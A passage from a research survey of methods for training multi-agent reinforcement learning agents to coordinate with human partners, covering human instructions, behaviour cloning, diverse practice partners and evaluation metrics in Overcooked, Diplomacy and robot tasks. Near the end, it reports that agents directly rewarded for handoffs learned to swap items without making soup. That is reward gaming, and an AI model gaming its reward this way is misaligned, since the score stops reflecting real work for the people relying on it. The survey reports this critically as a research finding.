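People did well with an agent trained to follow a sensible convention only once they knew which convention it followed. So the instruction evidently helped largely by letting the person adapt to the agent. Hu and Sadigh didn't give people a written description of the uninstructed agent's habits. Doing so would have shown how much of the gain came from having a partner whose habits are easy to describe.

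This form of help takes very little effort, but the instruction stays fixed throughout training, so it can't be used to correct agents while they learn. Hu and Sadigh also tried adding instructions to an agent that had finished training. This lowered its score in self-play and barely improved its coordination with agents that had trained on the same instruction. A person who changes their mind about the convention therefore has to train a new agent.

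### Guiding one member of the team

People can't always instruct every agent. At a busy junction, for example, a controller might be able to tell one car to yield but not reach all the others. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives an extra goal to a single agent and relies on the rest to adapt. Every agent earns the task reward, and the chosen agent also earns a bonus for meeting the extra goal.

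In the corridor where both directions are worth 10, suppose the first cook gets 1 extra point for walking clockwise. Early in training, the second cook still chooses directions at random, so the first can expect 6 points from going clockwise and 5 from going anticlockwise, and it begins to favour clockwise. The second cook gets no bonus but now does better by going the same way. The bonus comes too late if both cooks have already settled on anticlockwise, because the first would give up 10 points to gain 1 by turning round alone. The accompanying theory shows that a best intervention exists, but not that training will find it.

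The full method also gives the chosen agent a small extra network that combines its observations with a measure of the extra goal. With the bonus alone, the agents still achieved the extra goal but did worse at the main task.

In Hanabi, the extra goal was a human convention called "5 Save", in which players give hints to stop a partner from throwing away a five. Guiding one player was enough for the agents to adopt it reliably. When the researchers guided all the players at once, the teams scored about as well on the task but often failed to achieve the extra goal, perhaps because it is hard to give several agents goals that don't interfere with one another.

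The person has to write the convention as a reward formula, which takes more skill than commenting on a video. The extra goal also must not conflict with the main task, so the method, like the instruction in Say-Select, can select among good solutions but is not designed to overrule the designer's reward. The experiments always guided the same agent, so how to choose which agent to guide remains an open question.

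### Driving one robot at a time

Many skills are easier to demonstrate than to describe, but one person can hardly demonstrate for a whole team at once. In *R2BC*, Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) had this difficulty when they tried to drive three robots with three joysticks on two game controllers. They often focused on only one or two robots, or laid the controllers flat and worked the sticks with both hands.

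Their alternative, round-robin behaviour cloning, lets the person drive one robot per episode, taking each in turn, while the others follow their current policies. Each robot learns to copy the actions recorded while the person was driving it. The policies update at regular intervals, so the person gets steadily better teammates.

Mattson and colleagues first tested this in four simulated tasks with two or three robots, using an artificial expert as the demonstrator. The robots did as well as or better than a team that learned from an expert controlling all the robots at once, even though the expert's joint demonstrations were nearly perfect. Those demonstrations contained few mistakes to recover from, which is the same gap in coverage that causes problems in learning from recordings of good teamwork. A half-trained teammate gets in the way, so the demonstrator has to show how to respond.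 The results were unreliable when the teammates stood still or moved at random during the demonstrations.

For tests on three physical robots, the researchers themselves gave 240 demonstrations per task for each method by driving the robots in simulation. In one task the robots drove to separate goals, and in the other they pushed a long block together. A supervisor could also step in up to twice per trial to drive a stuck robot for three seconds. The table gives the round-robin team's average score over five starting positions, as a multiple of the score of the team that learned from joint demonstrations.

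| Corrections allowed | Driving to goals | Pushing a block |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 3.25 times (p = .077) | 5.9 times (p = .013) |
| One | 3.92 times (p = .009) | 5.84 times (p = .011) |
| Two | 3.36 times (p < .005) | 3.16 times (p = .024) |

Without corrections, the difference in the driving task isn't statistically significant. The two teams also differed in more than their demonstrations, because each round-robin robot had its own policy while a single central policy controlled the other team. In simulation, switching from a central policy to separate ones considerably improved results in the package-pushing task, even with the same demonstrations. Separate policies probably also explain some of the advantage in pushing the block.

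Of the methods discussed here, round-robin cloning gives the person the most control, because it uses no reward. If the demonstrator always keeps out of a narrow passage, the robots learn to keep out of it, even if that lowers their score. But robots that only copy a person are unlikely to outperform that person.

Zhang, Mattson and Brown (2026), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, remove this ceiling by adding a reward. Each agent's imitation policy suggests one action and a second policy, which learns by trial and error, suggests another, so three agents have eight possible joint actions. Learned estimates of the team's return are used to score all eight, and the team usually takes one of the best. The trial-and-error policy also learns to copy the imitation policy, but mainly in situations where the imitated action has the higher estimated return. After training,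 each agent needs only its own trial-and-error policy.

In a simulated task where three agents lift a package on a beam, the artificial demonstrator succeeded 37% of the time, the imitation policies 29%, and the final team 42%. Three comparison methods, two of which also used the demonstrations, hardly ever succeeded.

One of the researchers then gave 24 demonstrations of a different task, in which two agents steer a ball down a narrow corridor. Only 13 of them reached the goal. The lowest score in this task is −200, which means that the ball never got close. The imitation policies scored −143 and the final team −88, while the better of two other methods that used the same demonstrations scored −109. The final team had scored −69 with demonstrations from a script, so human inconsistency lowered its score moderately.

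This improvement reduces the person's authority over the team. Zhang, Mattson and Brown assume that the team's reward is known and use the demonstrations to make learning easier. If the demonstrator avoids the passage but going through it earns more reward, the estimates will eventually rank going through higher, and the agents will stop copying the detour. The researchers suggest replacing the known reward with one learned from people's preferences, so that the same person could supply both the demonstrations and the preferences.

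### Asking for help on the job

People can also help after training has ended. In *HARP* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2024), agents learn to fight StarCraft battles without human input, dividing themselves into groups as they train. Once trained, they can ask a person to regroup them during a battle. *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) similarly brings people into teams of language-model agents.

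The agents ask a person for help when the variance in estimated values, within and between groups, exceeds the highest of ten recent readings. The person sees a map with the agents' positions and health, then proposes new groups and actions. If a separate network estimates that the proposed groups have no higher value than the current ones, the person has to try again.

The trigger detects unusual disagreement, which doesn't always mean the team is in trouble. If the variance only fluctuated at random, the latest value would exceed all of the previous ten about 9% of the time, even in a battle the team was winning comfortably. In practice, the agents' requests for help rose with difficulty, from 2.61% of steps on the easiest map to around 20% on two harder ones.

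The team won every battle on all six maps with help, compared with an average of about 90% without it. Its lowest win rate without help was 65.6%, on a map where five agents face six opponents. These results don't show that better grouping was responsible, because the person also chose the agents' actions in a fifth of the steps. Hu, Shi and colleagues don't say how many people took part or how skilled they were.

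The help also doesn't change the agents' policies, so they may need the person again if the same situation comes up in the next battle. The three-second corrections to Mattson and colleagues' robots have the same limitation.

### How much work each method takes

| Method | What the person does | When | Amount of human help in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| M³HF | Comments on videos | During pauses in training | At most five rounds of comments |
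| Hu and Sadigh | Writes an instruction | Before training | One instruction per agent |
| Targeted intervention | Writes an extra goal for one agent | Before training | One reward formula |
| Round-robin cloning | Drives one robot at a time | Throughout training | 240 demonstrations per task |
| Zhang, Mattson and Brown | Drives one agent at a time | Before learning from the reward | 24 demonstrations |
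| HARP | Proposes groups and actions | During use | Under 25% of steps on every map |

These amounts aren't directly comparable. A HARP operator may act in only a few per cent of steps but has to stay available throughout the battle and every later one. Five rounds of comments take far less time than 240 demonstrations, but they work only if the person can put the problem into words and GPT-4o has a template that fits it. The tasks also differ, so the scores don't show which kind of help improves a team most per hour of a person's time. To find out, researchers would have to give the same people equal time with each method on one task.

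They would also need people who didn't build the system. The researchers themselves gave the human demonstrations in both round-robin studies, and they knew how the robots learned. In *Multi-Robot Learning from Human Feedback*, Mattson (2026) plans trials with human participants, as well as a method that combines demonstrations with corrections and preferences.

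## How are agents trained for human partners they have not met?

An agent learns from millions of steps of play, far more than any person would play with it, so it has to practise with stand-ins. Designers can build these from recordings of people, which capture people's actual habits but are rarely plentiful enough. Or they can train many different artificial partners and hope that real people resemble some of them. These partners are easy to produce but may not play as people do.

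### Why a copy of human play breaks down

A behaviour-cloned policy has little data to guide it outside the recorded situations, and it soon leaves them, because each mistake leads to a less familiar situation where further mistakes are more likely. If a cloned cook had a 1% chance at every step of leaving the recorded situations, it would have less than a 2% chance of staying within them for a whole 400-step round. A learning teammate makes this worse because it does things that no person did in the recordings, which show people playing with people.

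Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo note in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) that clones of Overcooked players tend to favour one dominant action and sometimes stall until a random move frees them. A single clone also blends the people it copies. If half the recorded players circled the kitchen clockwise and half anticlockwise, a clone with no memory might keep changing direction, which none of the players did. An agent that trains with such a partner learns to work around the clone's behaviour, which only partly prepares it to work with a person.

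### Staying close to human play while improving

One remedy is to let the copy improve by trial and error but penalise it for straying from human play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applies this to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory. Players all move at the same time and need one another's support to make progress. In the "no-press" version, they can communicate only through their moves.

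Each player $i$ maximizes

$$\tilde u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the expected score and $\tau_i$ is a policy cloned from human games. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the player's policy has moved from the clone, and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving. If each action has a known value $Q(a)$, the best policy under this penalty is

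$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose people support an ally 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time, but attacking is worth 0.1 more. The player attacks 11% of the time with $\lambda = 1$, 23% of the time with $\lambda = 0.1$, and almost always with $\lambda = 0.01$. Hu and Sadigh's agent combined action values with a written instruction in much the same way.

Bakhtin and colleagues use several values of $\lambda$ at once. To predict the other players' moves, the agent assumes that some stick closely to human habits and others play more strongly. It then chooses its own move with a low $\lambda$. The predicted players are human-like but make fewer blunders than a clone, and the agent can play better than they do.

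The agent, Diplodocus, has two versions trained with different ranges of $\lambda$. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, four agents played 50 games each. Each game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent. An average player would score about 14%. The last column comes from separate games among a mixture of agents.

| Agent | Use of human games in training | Score with people (standard error) | Score with other agents |
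|---|---|---:|---:|
| Diplodocus-High | Clone as anchor throughout | 27% (4) | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Clone as anchor throughout, looser | 26% (4) | 29% |
| BRBot | Best response to clones | 23% (4) | 18% |
| DORA | None | 13% (3) | 13% |

Diplodocus-High had the highest rating of the 43 participants who played at least five games, but Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error are too wide to conclude that it was better than the best people, or even than BRBot. Its lead over DORA is much clearer. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three said they would most like to cooperate with a Diplodocus agent.

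Another agent started as a clone of human players but then trained in self-play without the penalty, and its moves drifted away from human play. This suggests that starting from a clone is not enough by itself.

The method depends on a good clone, and training one takes a lot of data. Bakhtin and colleagues set aside about 630 human games just to check predictions, whereas Carroll and colleagues had about 16 recordings for each kitchen.

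### Many artificial partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, avoid recordings altogether. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has three steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, changing only the random seed. Each agent can settle on its own conventions.
2. Save three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and finished. This gives 96 partners, from beginners to experts, without any extra training.
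3. Freeze all 96 and train a new agent with partners drawn at random from them. The new agent learns a best response to the whole set $\Pi$:

$$\max_\pi \frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{\pi_k\in\Pi} J(\pi,\pi_k)$$

The partners are frozen, so they can't develop a private convention with the new agent. The agent has to adapt to their conventions. Its network has a memory, which lets it use what a partner has done so far in the game.

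Strouse and colleagues tested what the early versions contribute by leaving them out. The table gives average deliveries per game over five kitchens.

| Partner in the test | Trained with all versions | Trained with finished versions only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The last row is unsurprising, since only one of the two agents had practised with beginners. The result with the human proxy is more interesting because both agents had practised with the finished policies from all 32 runs, yet the one that had not practised with their early versions made fewer than half as many deliveries as the other. This fits the view of Gessler and colleagues that agents in Overcooked fail mostly because they meet unfamiliar states, which clumsy partners often produce.

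In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games across the five kitchens. Averaged over the kitchens, teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent made more deliveries than teams with any other agent tested (p < .001), including one trained with a cloned partner. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others. In kitchens with two pots, people and this agent used both pots about equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

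Strouse and colleagues trained the cloned partner in this comparison on little data, half of what they recorded from five human games per kitchen.

### Partners who want something else

All 96 partners share the goal of raising the official score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows why this is a problem in a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup but the tomatoes are far away. Onion soup is more efficient, so every partner from Fictitious Co-Play makes it. An agent trained with these partners never sees anyone cook tomatoes, so it adds onions to a person's tomato soup.

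More random seeds wouldn't help much, because every run is drawn to the same efficient recipe. The paper's method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), instead gives each practice partner its own hidden reward:

$$R_w(s,a_1,a_2) = w^\top \phi(s,a_1,a_2)$$

The features $\phi$ record events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and the weights $w$ are random. A partner with a positive weight on tomatoes and a negative one on onions learns to favor tomatoes and avoid onions. During training, its teammate pursues the official score. The designers then keep the biased partner and discard the teammate.

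Many different weights lead to the same behaviour, so the method keeps only partners whose event counts differ enough. Skipping this filter makes the set larger but lowers the final agent's scores. The final agent trains with the remaining biased partners and some ordinary ones.

The researchers prove that any fixed human policy is optimal for some hidden reward. This is a weak result, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. The method's usefulness in practice depends on whether the designers choose events that describe what people care about.

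The final agent still maximizes the official score. It helps the tomato enthusiast because tomato soup earns the most points with that partner. It has no incentive to respect a wish that only lowers the score, such as leaving a particular pot empty.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* tested HSP and other agents with 60 volunteers in five groups, one per kitchen. The volunteers first played freely and then tried to score as highly as possible. In Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, HSP scored about the same as the other agents. It scored higher in Counter Circuit, where it passed onions over the counter more often, and in a kitchen with many orders, where it used a middle pot that the other agents neglected. In Distant Tomato, it made the fewest mistakes with ingredients and was the only agent that correctly added tomatoes to a partner's unfinished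 tomato soup.

The difference was larger with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, though few people are that single-minded. In the sample games, the team scored 300 with HSP and between 0 and 20 with the other methods.

### Learning a space of partner styles

A set of training partners still leaves gaps between their styles of play. For example, one partner may always pass onions over the counter and another may never do so, while a person might do it occasionally. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) fills these gaps with GAMMA, a method that learns a continuous space of styles from recorded games.

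GAMMA uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder $q$ compresses a player's game $\tau$ into 16 numbers, $z$. The decoder $p$ uses $z$ and the game so far to predict the player's next action. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|\tau)}\left[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z,\tau_{<t})\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

The sum rewards accurate predictions. The penalty keeps the encoded games close to a standard normal distribution, so a random draw of $z$ is likely to give a plausible player. GAMMA trains the new agent by drawing a new $z$ for each episode and using the decoder with that $z$ as the partner.

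The recorded games can come from people, artificial partners or both. When both are used, the networks first learn from 100,000 games between artificial partners. GAMMA then encodes a small number of human games, averages the encodings to get $\bar z$, and draws practice partners from around that point. It also adjusts the decoder to the human games. A few human games can help a lot because they are only needed to locate people in a space the networks have already learned.

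The researchers recruited 80 people, who played one-minute games with nine agents, seven of which are in the table. MEP is like Fictitious Co-Play but also rewards the training partners for behaving differently from one another. Multi-strategy Counter is a version of Counter Circuit with onions and tomatoes.

| Source of practice partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---:|---:|
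| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play, with GAMMA | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| MEP | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| MEP, with GAMMA | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Clone of human play | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Human games, with GAMMA | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| MEP and human games, with GAMMA | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The combined version did best in both kitchens, but its lead over the clone-trained agent in Multi-strategy Counter was not significant (p = .43). GAMMA clearly improved on Fictitious Co-Play. With MEP partners, it helped in Multi-strategy Counter but not significantly in Counter Circuit (p = .64). With human games alone, the average in Multi-strategy Counter fell.

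Some reported p-values are as low as $10^{-113}$, which is hard to believe for 80 people playing short games. The analysis may have treated repeated measurements as independent, so the smaller differences deserve caution.

GAMMA also can't produce strategies that are missing from its data. One of the omitted agents trained with partners that had never learned to use tomatoes, and it scored 27.1 in Multi-strategy Counter. Adding GAMMA raised its score only to 34.7.

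### Working out the partner's style during the game

GAMMA's agent has to recognise a partner's style without explicit help. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) add a running estimate of that style. They build a similar space of styles, divide it into clusters, and train one agent that receives the partner's cluster as an input.

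With a new partner the cluster is unknown, so the agent gives each of the $K$ clusters a weight $w_c$. At every step, each cluster's decoder predicts what the partner will do. If the partner then takes action $a$, the weights change in two stages:

$$\tilde w_c = \frac{w_c\, p_c(a)^{\eta}}{\sum_j w_j\, p_j(a)^{\eta}}, \qquad w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Clusters that predicted the action gain weight. The agent then spreads a small share $\alpha$ of the total weight evenly across all clusters, so that no cluster's weight falls to zero. It plays its response to the cluster with the highest weight.

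Suppose there are two clusters, "passes onions" and "carries onions", and each action the partner takes is six times as likely under one as under the other. With $\eta = 1$ and no sharing, ten passes in a row would make the weight on "passes onions" about 60 million times the weight on "carries onions". If the partner then began carrying, the estimate would take 11 more actions to switch to "carries onions", compared with two if weight is shared at $\alpha = 0.1$.

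Li and colleagues trained their agents without human data, using three kinds of artificial partners. They compared their method with GAMMA and with an ordinary agent trained directly with the same partners. In tests with unfamiliar artificial partners, their method scored highest in three of four kitchens. With one set of practice partners, it scored 842 in the Open kitchen, compared with 574 for GAMMA and 470 for the ordinary agent. In the fourth kitchen, Forced Coordination, the ordinary agent did better every time. Li and colleagues suspect this is because neither cook in that kitchen can score alone, so a learner with unhelpful partners gets little reward to learn from.

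They then recruited 119 people, who each played in one of three kitchens for four minutes with each agent. The new method scored significantly higher than both alternatives (p < .05). People also trusted it more than the ordinary agent and rated its team fluency higher.

The weighting rule's mathematical guarantee limits only the errors in predicting the partner. An agent can predict a stranger's next move fairly well and still respond badly to it.

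### Blocked states and partner-aware skills

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create varied partners by making them take detours. Training picks a state $\tilde s$ that the agents have visited and penalises a partner for coming near it:

$$\tilde R = R - \frac{\alpha}{\lVert s_{t+1}-\tilde s\rVert + \epsilon}$$

A training partner that is blocked from one state still has to do the task, so it learns another way of doing it. Blocking a different state changes what it learns. One policy can play all these partners because it receives the blocked state as an input, so there is no need to train dozens of agents separately. The final agent doesn't receive this input. It earns the normal reward and trains partly with copies of itself and partly with the blocked partners.

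Blocking an essential state, such as picking up a dish, would make a partner useless. The algorithm therefore estimates how much value a partner loses when a state is blocked, and gradually blocks states with large losses less often.

In one test, four agents have to reach four different goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Agents trained with state blocking scored 957 in cross-play and those trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored 236, although both scored over 980 with copies of themselves. In Counter Circuit, state blocking scored 168 in cross-play and Fictitious Co-Play scored 107. Without blocked partners, state blocking's score there fell to 38. Kang and colleagues tuned their own method for each environment but used the official versions of the competing methods, which may have widened the difference.

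Forty people then played one-minute games in the five original kitchens. State blocking scored highest in all five, with the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for fluency. Kang and colleagues report these scores only relative to the score of a self-play agent paired with itself, so we can't compare them with scores from other studies.

Ahmad and colleagues change the agent's side of the problem. Their agent has a "manager" that chooses among a handful of skills and a "controller" that carries out the chosen skill for a while. When such agents learn only from the score, all the skills tend to become the same. Ahmad and colleagues therefore add a bonus for each state $s$ visited while using skill $z$:

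$$b(s,z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{g(s,u_i)/T}}{\sum_{v} e^{g(s,v)/T}}$$

The states $u_1,\dots,u_n$ come from other uses of the same skill, including uses with different partners, while $v$ runs over states from all skills. The function $g$ measures how alike two states are in a learned description, and $T$ is a constant. The bonus is high when a skill's states are similar across uses and different from those of other skills. It dominates early in training and then fades as the score becomes more important. The manager still has to learn from the score which skill suits which partner.

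In the human study, 19 of 25 recruits completed games with this agent and with HiPT, an earlier agent that has skills but not this bonus:

| Kitchen | HiPT | Partner-aware skills |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cramped Room | 80.0 | 118.2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136.4 | 198.2 |
| Coordination Ring | 46.0 | 60.0 |
| Counter Circuit | 40.0 | 62.5 |
| Forced Coordination | 20.0 | 35.0 |

The gains are large, but Ahmad and colleagues compare against only one rival and report no significance tests. In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, their training also subtracts 20 points when the partner delivers a soup. This cancels the reward for the delivery, so the agent has a reason to make every delivery itself, even when a human partner would like to make some.

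### Partners who adapt in turn

The practice partners described so far may react to what the agent does, but unlike people, they don't learn how to work with it. When both partners adapt, they can get stuck waiting for each other to decide. Training two learning agents together doesn't solve this, because they develop a private convention.

*Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) proposes training in levels, and *NestRL* (2026) adds a human study. In their kitchen task, two cooks have to agree on one of three salads without talking, and each supplies one ingredient.

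- Level 0 consists of hand-designed policies that don't model their partner.
- Level 1 agents train with several frozen level-0 policies, so they learn to work out which salad the partner is making.
- The level-2 agent trains with several frozen level-1 agents, so it learns how an adaptive partner will respond to it.

Level-1 agents learned to wait, committing to a salad after their level-0 partner in 85.5% of episodes. The level-2 agent learned to lead. It committed before its level-1 partner in 79.6% of episodes, and when it did, the partner followed its choice 84% of the time. When its partners could make only some of the salads, the level-2 agent picked up one ingredient and watched how they responded before deciding.

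Biswas and colleagues also applied nested training to five existing agent designs. All five improved with adaptive partners they hadn't met, and one design's success rate rose from 35% to 92%. Their own design rose from 63% to 82%, so most of the benefit seems to come from the training and not from their network. However, the test partners were level-1 agents from the same kind of training, which favours an agent that has practised with level-1 agents.

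Nested training provably doesn't produce private signalling codes if level 0 contains none and a single policy can respond perfectly to every partner in the level below. This follows almost directly from the proof's definition of a private code as one that works with only one kind of partner. The proof doesn't show that level-1 agents adapt as people do.

The 25 people in the human study played two rounds of five episodes with each of two agents. They completed 79.6% of deliveries with the nested agent and 52.0% with PACE, an adaptive agent trained only with level-0 partners (p = .024). Their success rate rose during a round with the nested agent but stayed flat with PACE. They also rated the nested agent as more adaptive and felt less time pressure with it. These results are encouraging, but the study was small and used a single kitchen where the main difficulty is agreeing on a recipe.

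### Does human data help at equal training effort?

The cooking studies had conflicting results when they compared Fictitious Co-Play with an agent trained with a clone of human play. Fictitious Co-Play did better in the study by Strouse and colleagues, but in the GAMMA study the clone-trained agent scored about twice as much as Fictitious Co-Play in one kitchen and two and a half times as much in the other.

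Both comparisons were uneven. Strouse and colleagues trained their clone on very few recordings. The GAMMA researchers used 8 random seeds for Fictitious Co-Play instead of 32, and trained agents for 150 million steps if they used human data but 100 million if they did not. The choice of artificial partners also matters a great deal, since the agent trained with MEP partners beat the clone-trained agent in Counter Circuit but lost to it in Multi-strategy Counter.

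The best test of adding human data in that study is to compare the two versions of GAMMA that began with MEP partners. The version with human games scored higher, with 91.1 against 81.1 in Counter Circuit and 93.1 against 88.3 in Multi-strategy Counter. But it also had the extra 50 million steps of training, which could account for some or all of the gain.

Diplomacy provides better evidence. Bakhtin and colleagues compared agents after the same number of training steps and found that Diplodocus-High scored far higher than self-play agents trained without the penalty. The other players in that test were human-like bots, but the results of the tournament with people suggest the same. However, Diplomacy is partly competitive, and agents can learn from many more human games of Diplomacy than of the kitchen games.

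Even the rankings of methods that use no human data change from study to study. When paired with people in the Counter Circuit kitchen, the GAMMA researchers' MEP agent scored 76 and their Fictitious Co-Play agent scored 26. In cross-play in the same kitchen, Kang and colleagues measured 83 for MEP, 107 for Fictitious Co-Play and 74 for GAMMA. Different test partners and differences in how each group trained competing methods may each explain part of this.

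Human recordings can also be quicker to collect than their critics suggest. The 38 games collected for GAMMA on Multi-strategy Counter amount to about 40 minutes of play. None of the human studies of state blocking, partner-aware skills or nested training included an agent trained with clones of human players, so it isn't known whether using 40 minutes of recordings would outperform these methods or improve them when combined.

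## How is coordination with people measured, and what do the measures miss?

How well an agent seems to coordinate depends heavily on the partners researchers test it with. These can be the partners it trained with, agents from separate training runs, human proxies or real people. Each successive option comes closer to testing coordination with people, but is slower and harder to repeat.

### From training partners to real people

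An agent that scores highly with its training partners has learned the task, but the team may be relying on a convention that only they share. Cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, exposes such conventions with little effort. However, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *ZSC-Eval* that populations trained with different random seeds, settings and network designs had learned similar behaviour. An agent can therefore do well in cross-play without encountering much unfamiliar behaviour.

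Human proxies have some of people's habits, and researchers can run thousands of games with them at almost no cost. But how well a proxy imitates people depends on the recordings and the model used to build it, and unlike a person, it doesn't learn about its partner from one game to the next.

Real people are the partners that matter, but each can play only a few games, and their skill varies so much that small studies give uncertain results. People also make up for an agent's faults, as Carroll and colleagues' participants did when they learned to step out of the agent's way, so a team can score well even when its teamwork is bad.

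### A good score without teamwork

A team's score doesn't show whether its members coordinated. Suppose a person and an agent share Counter Circuit, where each cook can make soup alone. The person puts onions on the long counter for the agent to take, but the agent always walks round to fetch its own, so the person eventually gives up and cooks alone too. The person delivers three soups and the agent four, and the team earns 140 points. Another pair passes onions across the counter all game and also earns 140 points for seven soups. A team would get the same score if a very fast person delivered all seven while the agent stood still.

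Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, measure the difference by counting how often one player's action makes another's possible. They describe each action by the facts that must be true before it (its preconditions) and the facts it makes true (its effects). An interdependence is a pair of actions by different players in which the effects of the first supply preconditions of the second:

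$$\text{add}(a_j^{t}) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i^{t+k}), \qquad i \neq j$$

For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter, and the other can then pick it up. The interdependence is "constructive" if the onion ends up in a delivered soup and the cooks weren't just passing it back and forth.

They tested four agents in Counter Circuit and in Forced Coordination, where handoffs are unavoidable. Three were trained with Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and HSP, which were described earlier. The fourth was trained with COLE, from *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), which keeps adding training partners to fix pairings that work badly. The human partners were 36 university students, five of them in a pilot. Each was due to play 16 one-minute rounds after a practice round.

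The table gives averages per round. "Ignored" is the share of people's attempted handoffs, such as putting an onion on the counter, that the agent didn't take up.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive handoffs | Ignored | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive handoffs | Ignored |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
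| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

In Forced Coordination, teams with higher scores also had more constructive handoffs (a correlation of 0.81). In Counter Circuit the correlation was only 0.19, so the score was a poor indicator of whether the cooks were helping each other.

The strong correlation in Forced Coordination is largely a result of the layout. Each soup there needs three onions and a dish to cross the counter, so every 20 points requires four handoffs, and the average counts in the table are almost exactly a fifth of the scores. In Counter Circuit, COLE's 76 points represent nearly four soups, which need about 15 onions and dishes in total, but only about two of these changed hands.

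The agents did no better with a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the counter in Counter Circuit. MEP ignored 76% of its attempts and COLE ignored 89%. HSP and Fictitious Co-Play ignored them all and scored zero with this partner, so the ordinary score was enough to reveal the problem here.

The same experiments show that scores with human proxies can be misleading. In Counter Circuit, HSP scored 160 with the proxies, the highest of the four agents, but ranked third with people.

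### What a count of handoffs leaves out

A low handoff count doesn't always mean poor teamwork. Two cooks who each take one pot and keep out of each other's way are coordinating, although nothing passes between them. When paired with copies of themselves in Counter Circuit, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE made 10.2 constructive handoffs and HSP made 1.8. Passing onions evidently wasn't necessary for a good score at that level of play. A person may also put an onion on the counter just to free their hands, so some of the "ignored" handoff attempts were probably not attempts.

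Biswas, Palod and colleagues also trained three of the agents with an added reward for constructive handoffs. The agents made more of these handoffs, and their task scores stayed about the same. But the evidence consists of training curves, and no people played with the new agents.

Rewarding a measure of teamwork can also produce behaviour that only looks like teamwork. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) directly rewarded handoffs in a three-cook kitchen, and the agents learned to swap items without making progress on the soup. These agents scored 48 on average, compared with 105 for agents trained without the handoff reward. The rule against passing items back and forth should prevent the crudest version of this, but it wouldn't stop an agent from passing an onion that it could have cooked sooner itself.

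### Test partners built from rewards

*ZSC-Eval* is a shared set of tools for testing agents with partners that are neither copies of the training partners nor models of recorded play. To build each test partner, it adds a hidden reward like those in HSP to the game's reward $r$:

$$r_w(s,\mathbf{a}) = r(s,\mathbf{a}) + w^\top \phi(s,\mathbf{a})$$

At most three of the weights $w$ on the events $\phi$ are nonzero, and the partner still receives the original reward, so that it develops habits but also learns to make soup. Each partner trains alongside a teammate that learns the best response to it.

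This produces up to 194 candidates per kitchen, many of which are redundant. For example, the same teammate suits two cooks who only fetch onions, even if one of them rests between trips. *ZSC-Eval* therefore selects up to 30 partners whose best responses differ as much as possible, and adds less skilled versions of them from earlier in training.

An agent's coordination with a partner can be measured by dividing its score by the score of the best response to that partner. An agent that scores 60 out of a possible 80 gets 0.75. If it scores 120 out of a possible 240 with a better partner, it gets 0.5. By this measure, the agents tested did worse with skilled partners than with mediocre ones, a difference that raw scores would tend to hide. In a simulated football game, self-play agents got 0.20, while agents trained with six other methods got between 0.66 and 0.81.

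To test whether these partners predict results with people, the researchers recruited 152 participants and kept data from 145. Each played one round with each of seven agents in two kitchens. The table shows how closely three kinds of test partner reproduced the human ranking of five of the methods, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---:|---:|
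| ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Human proxies | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

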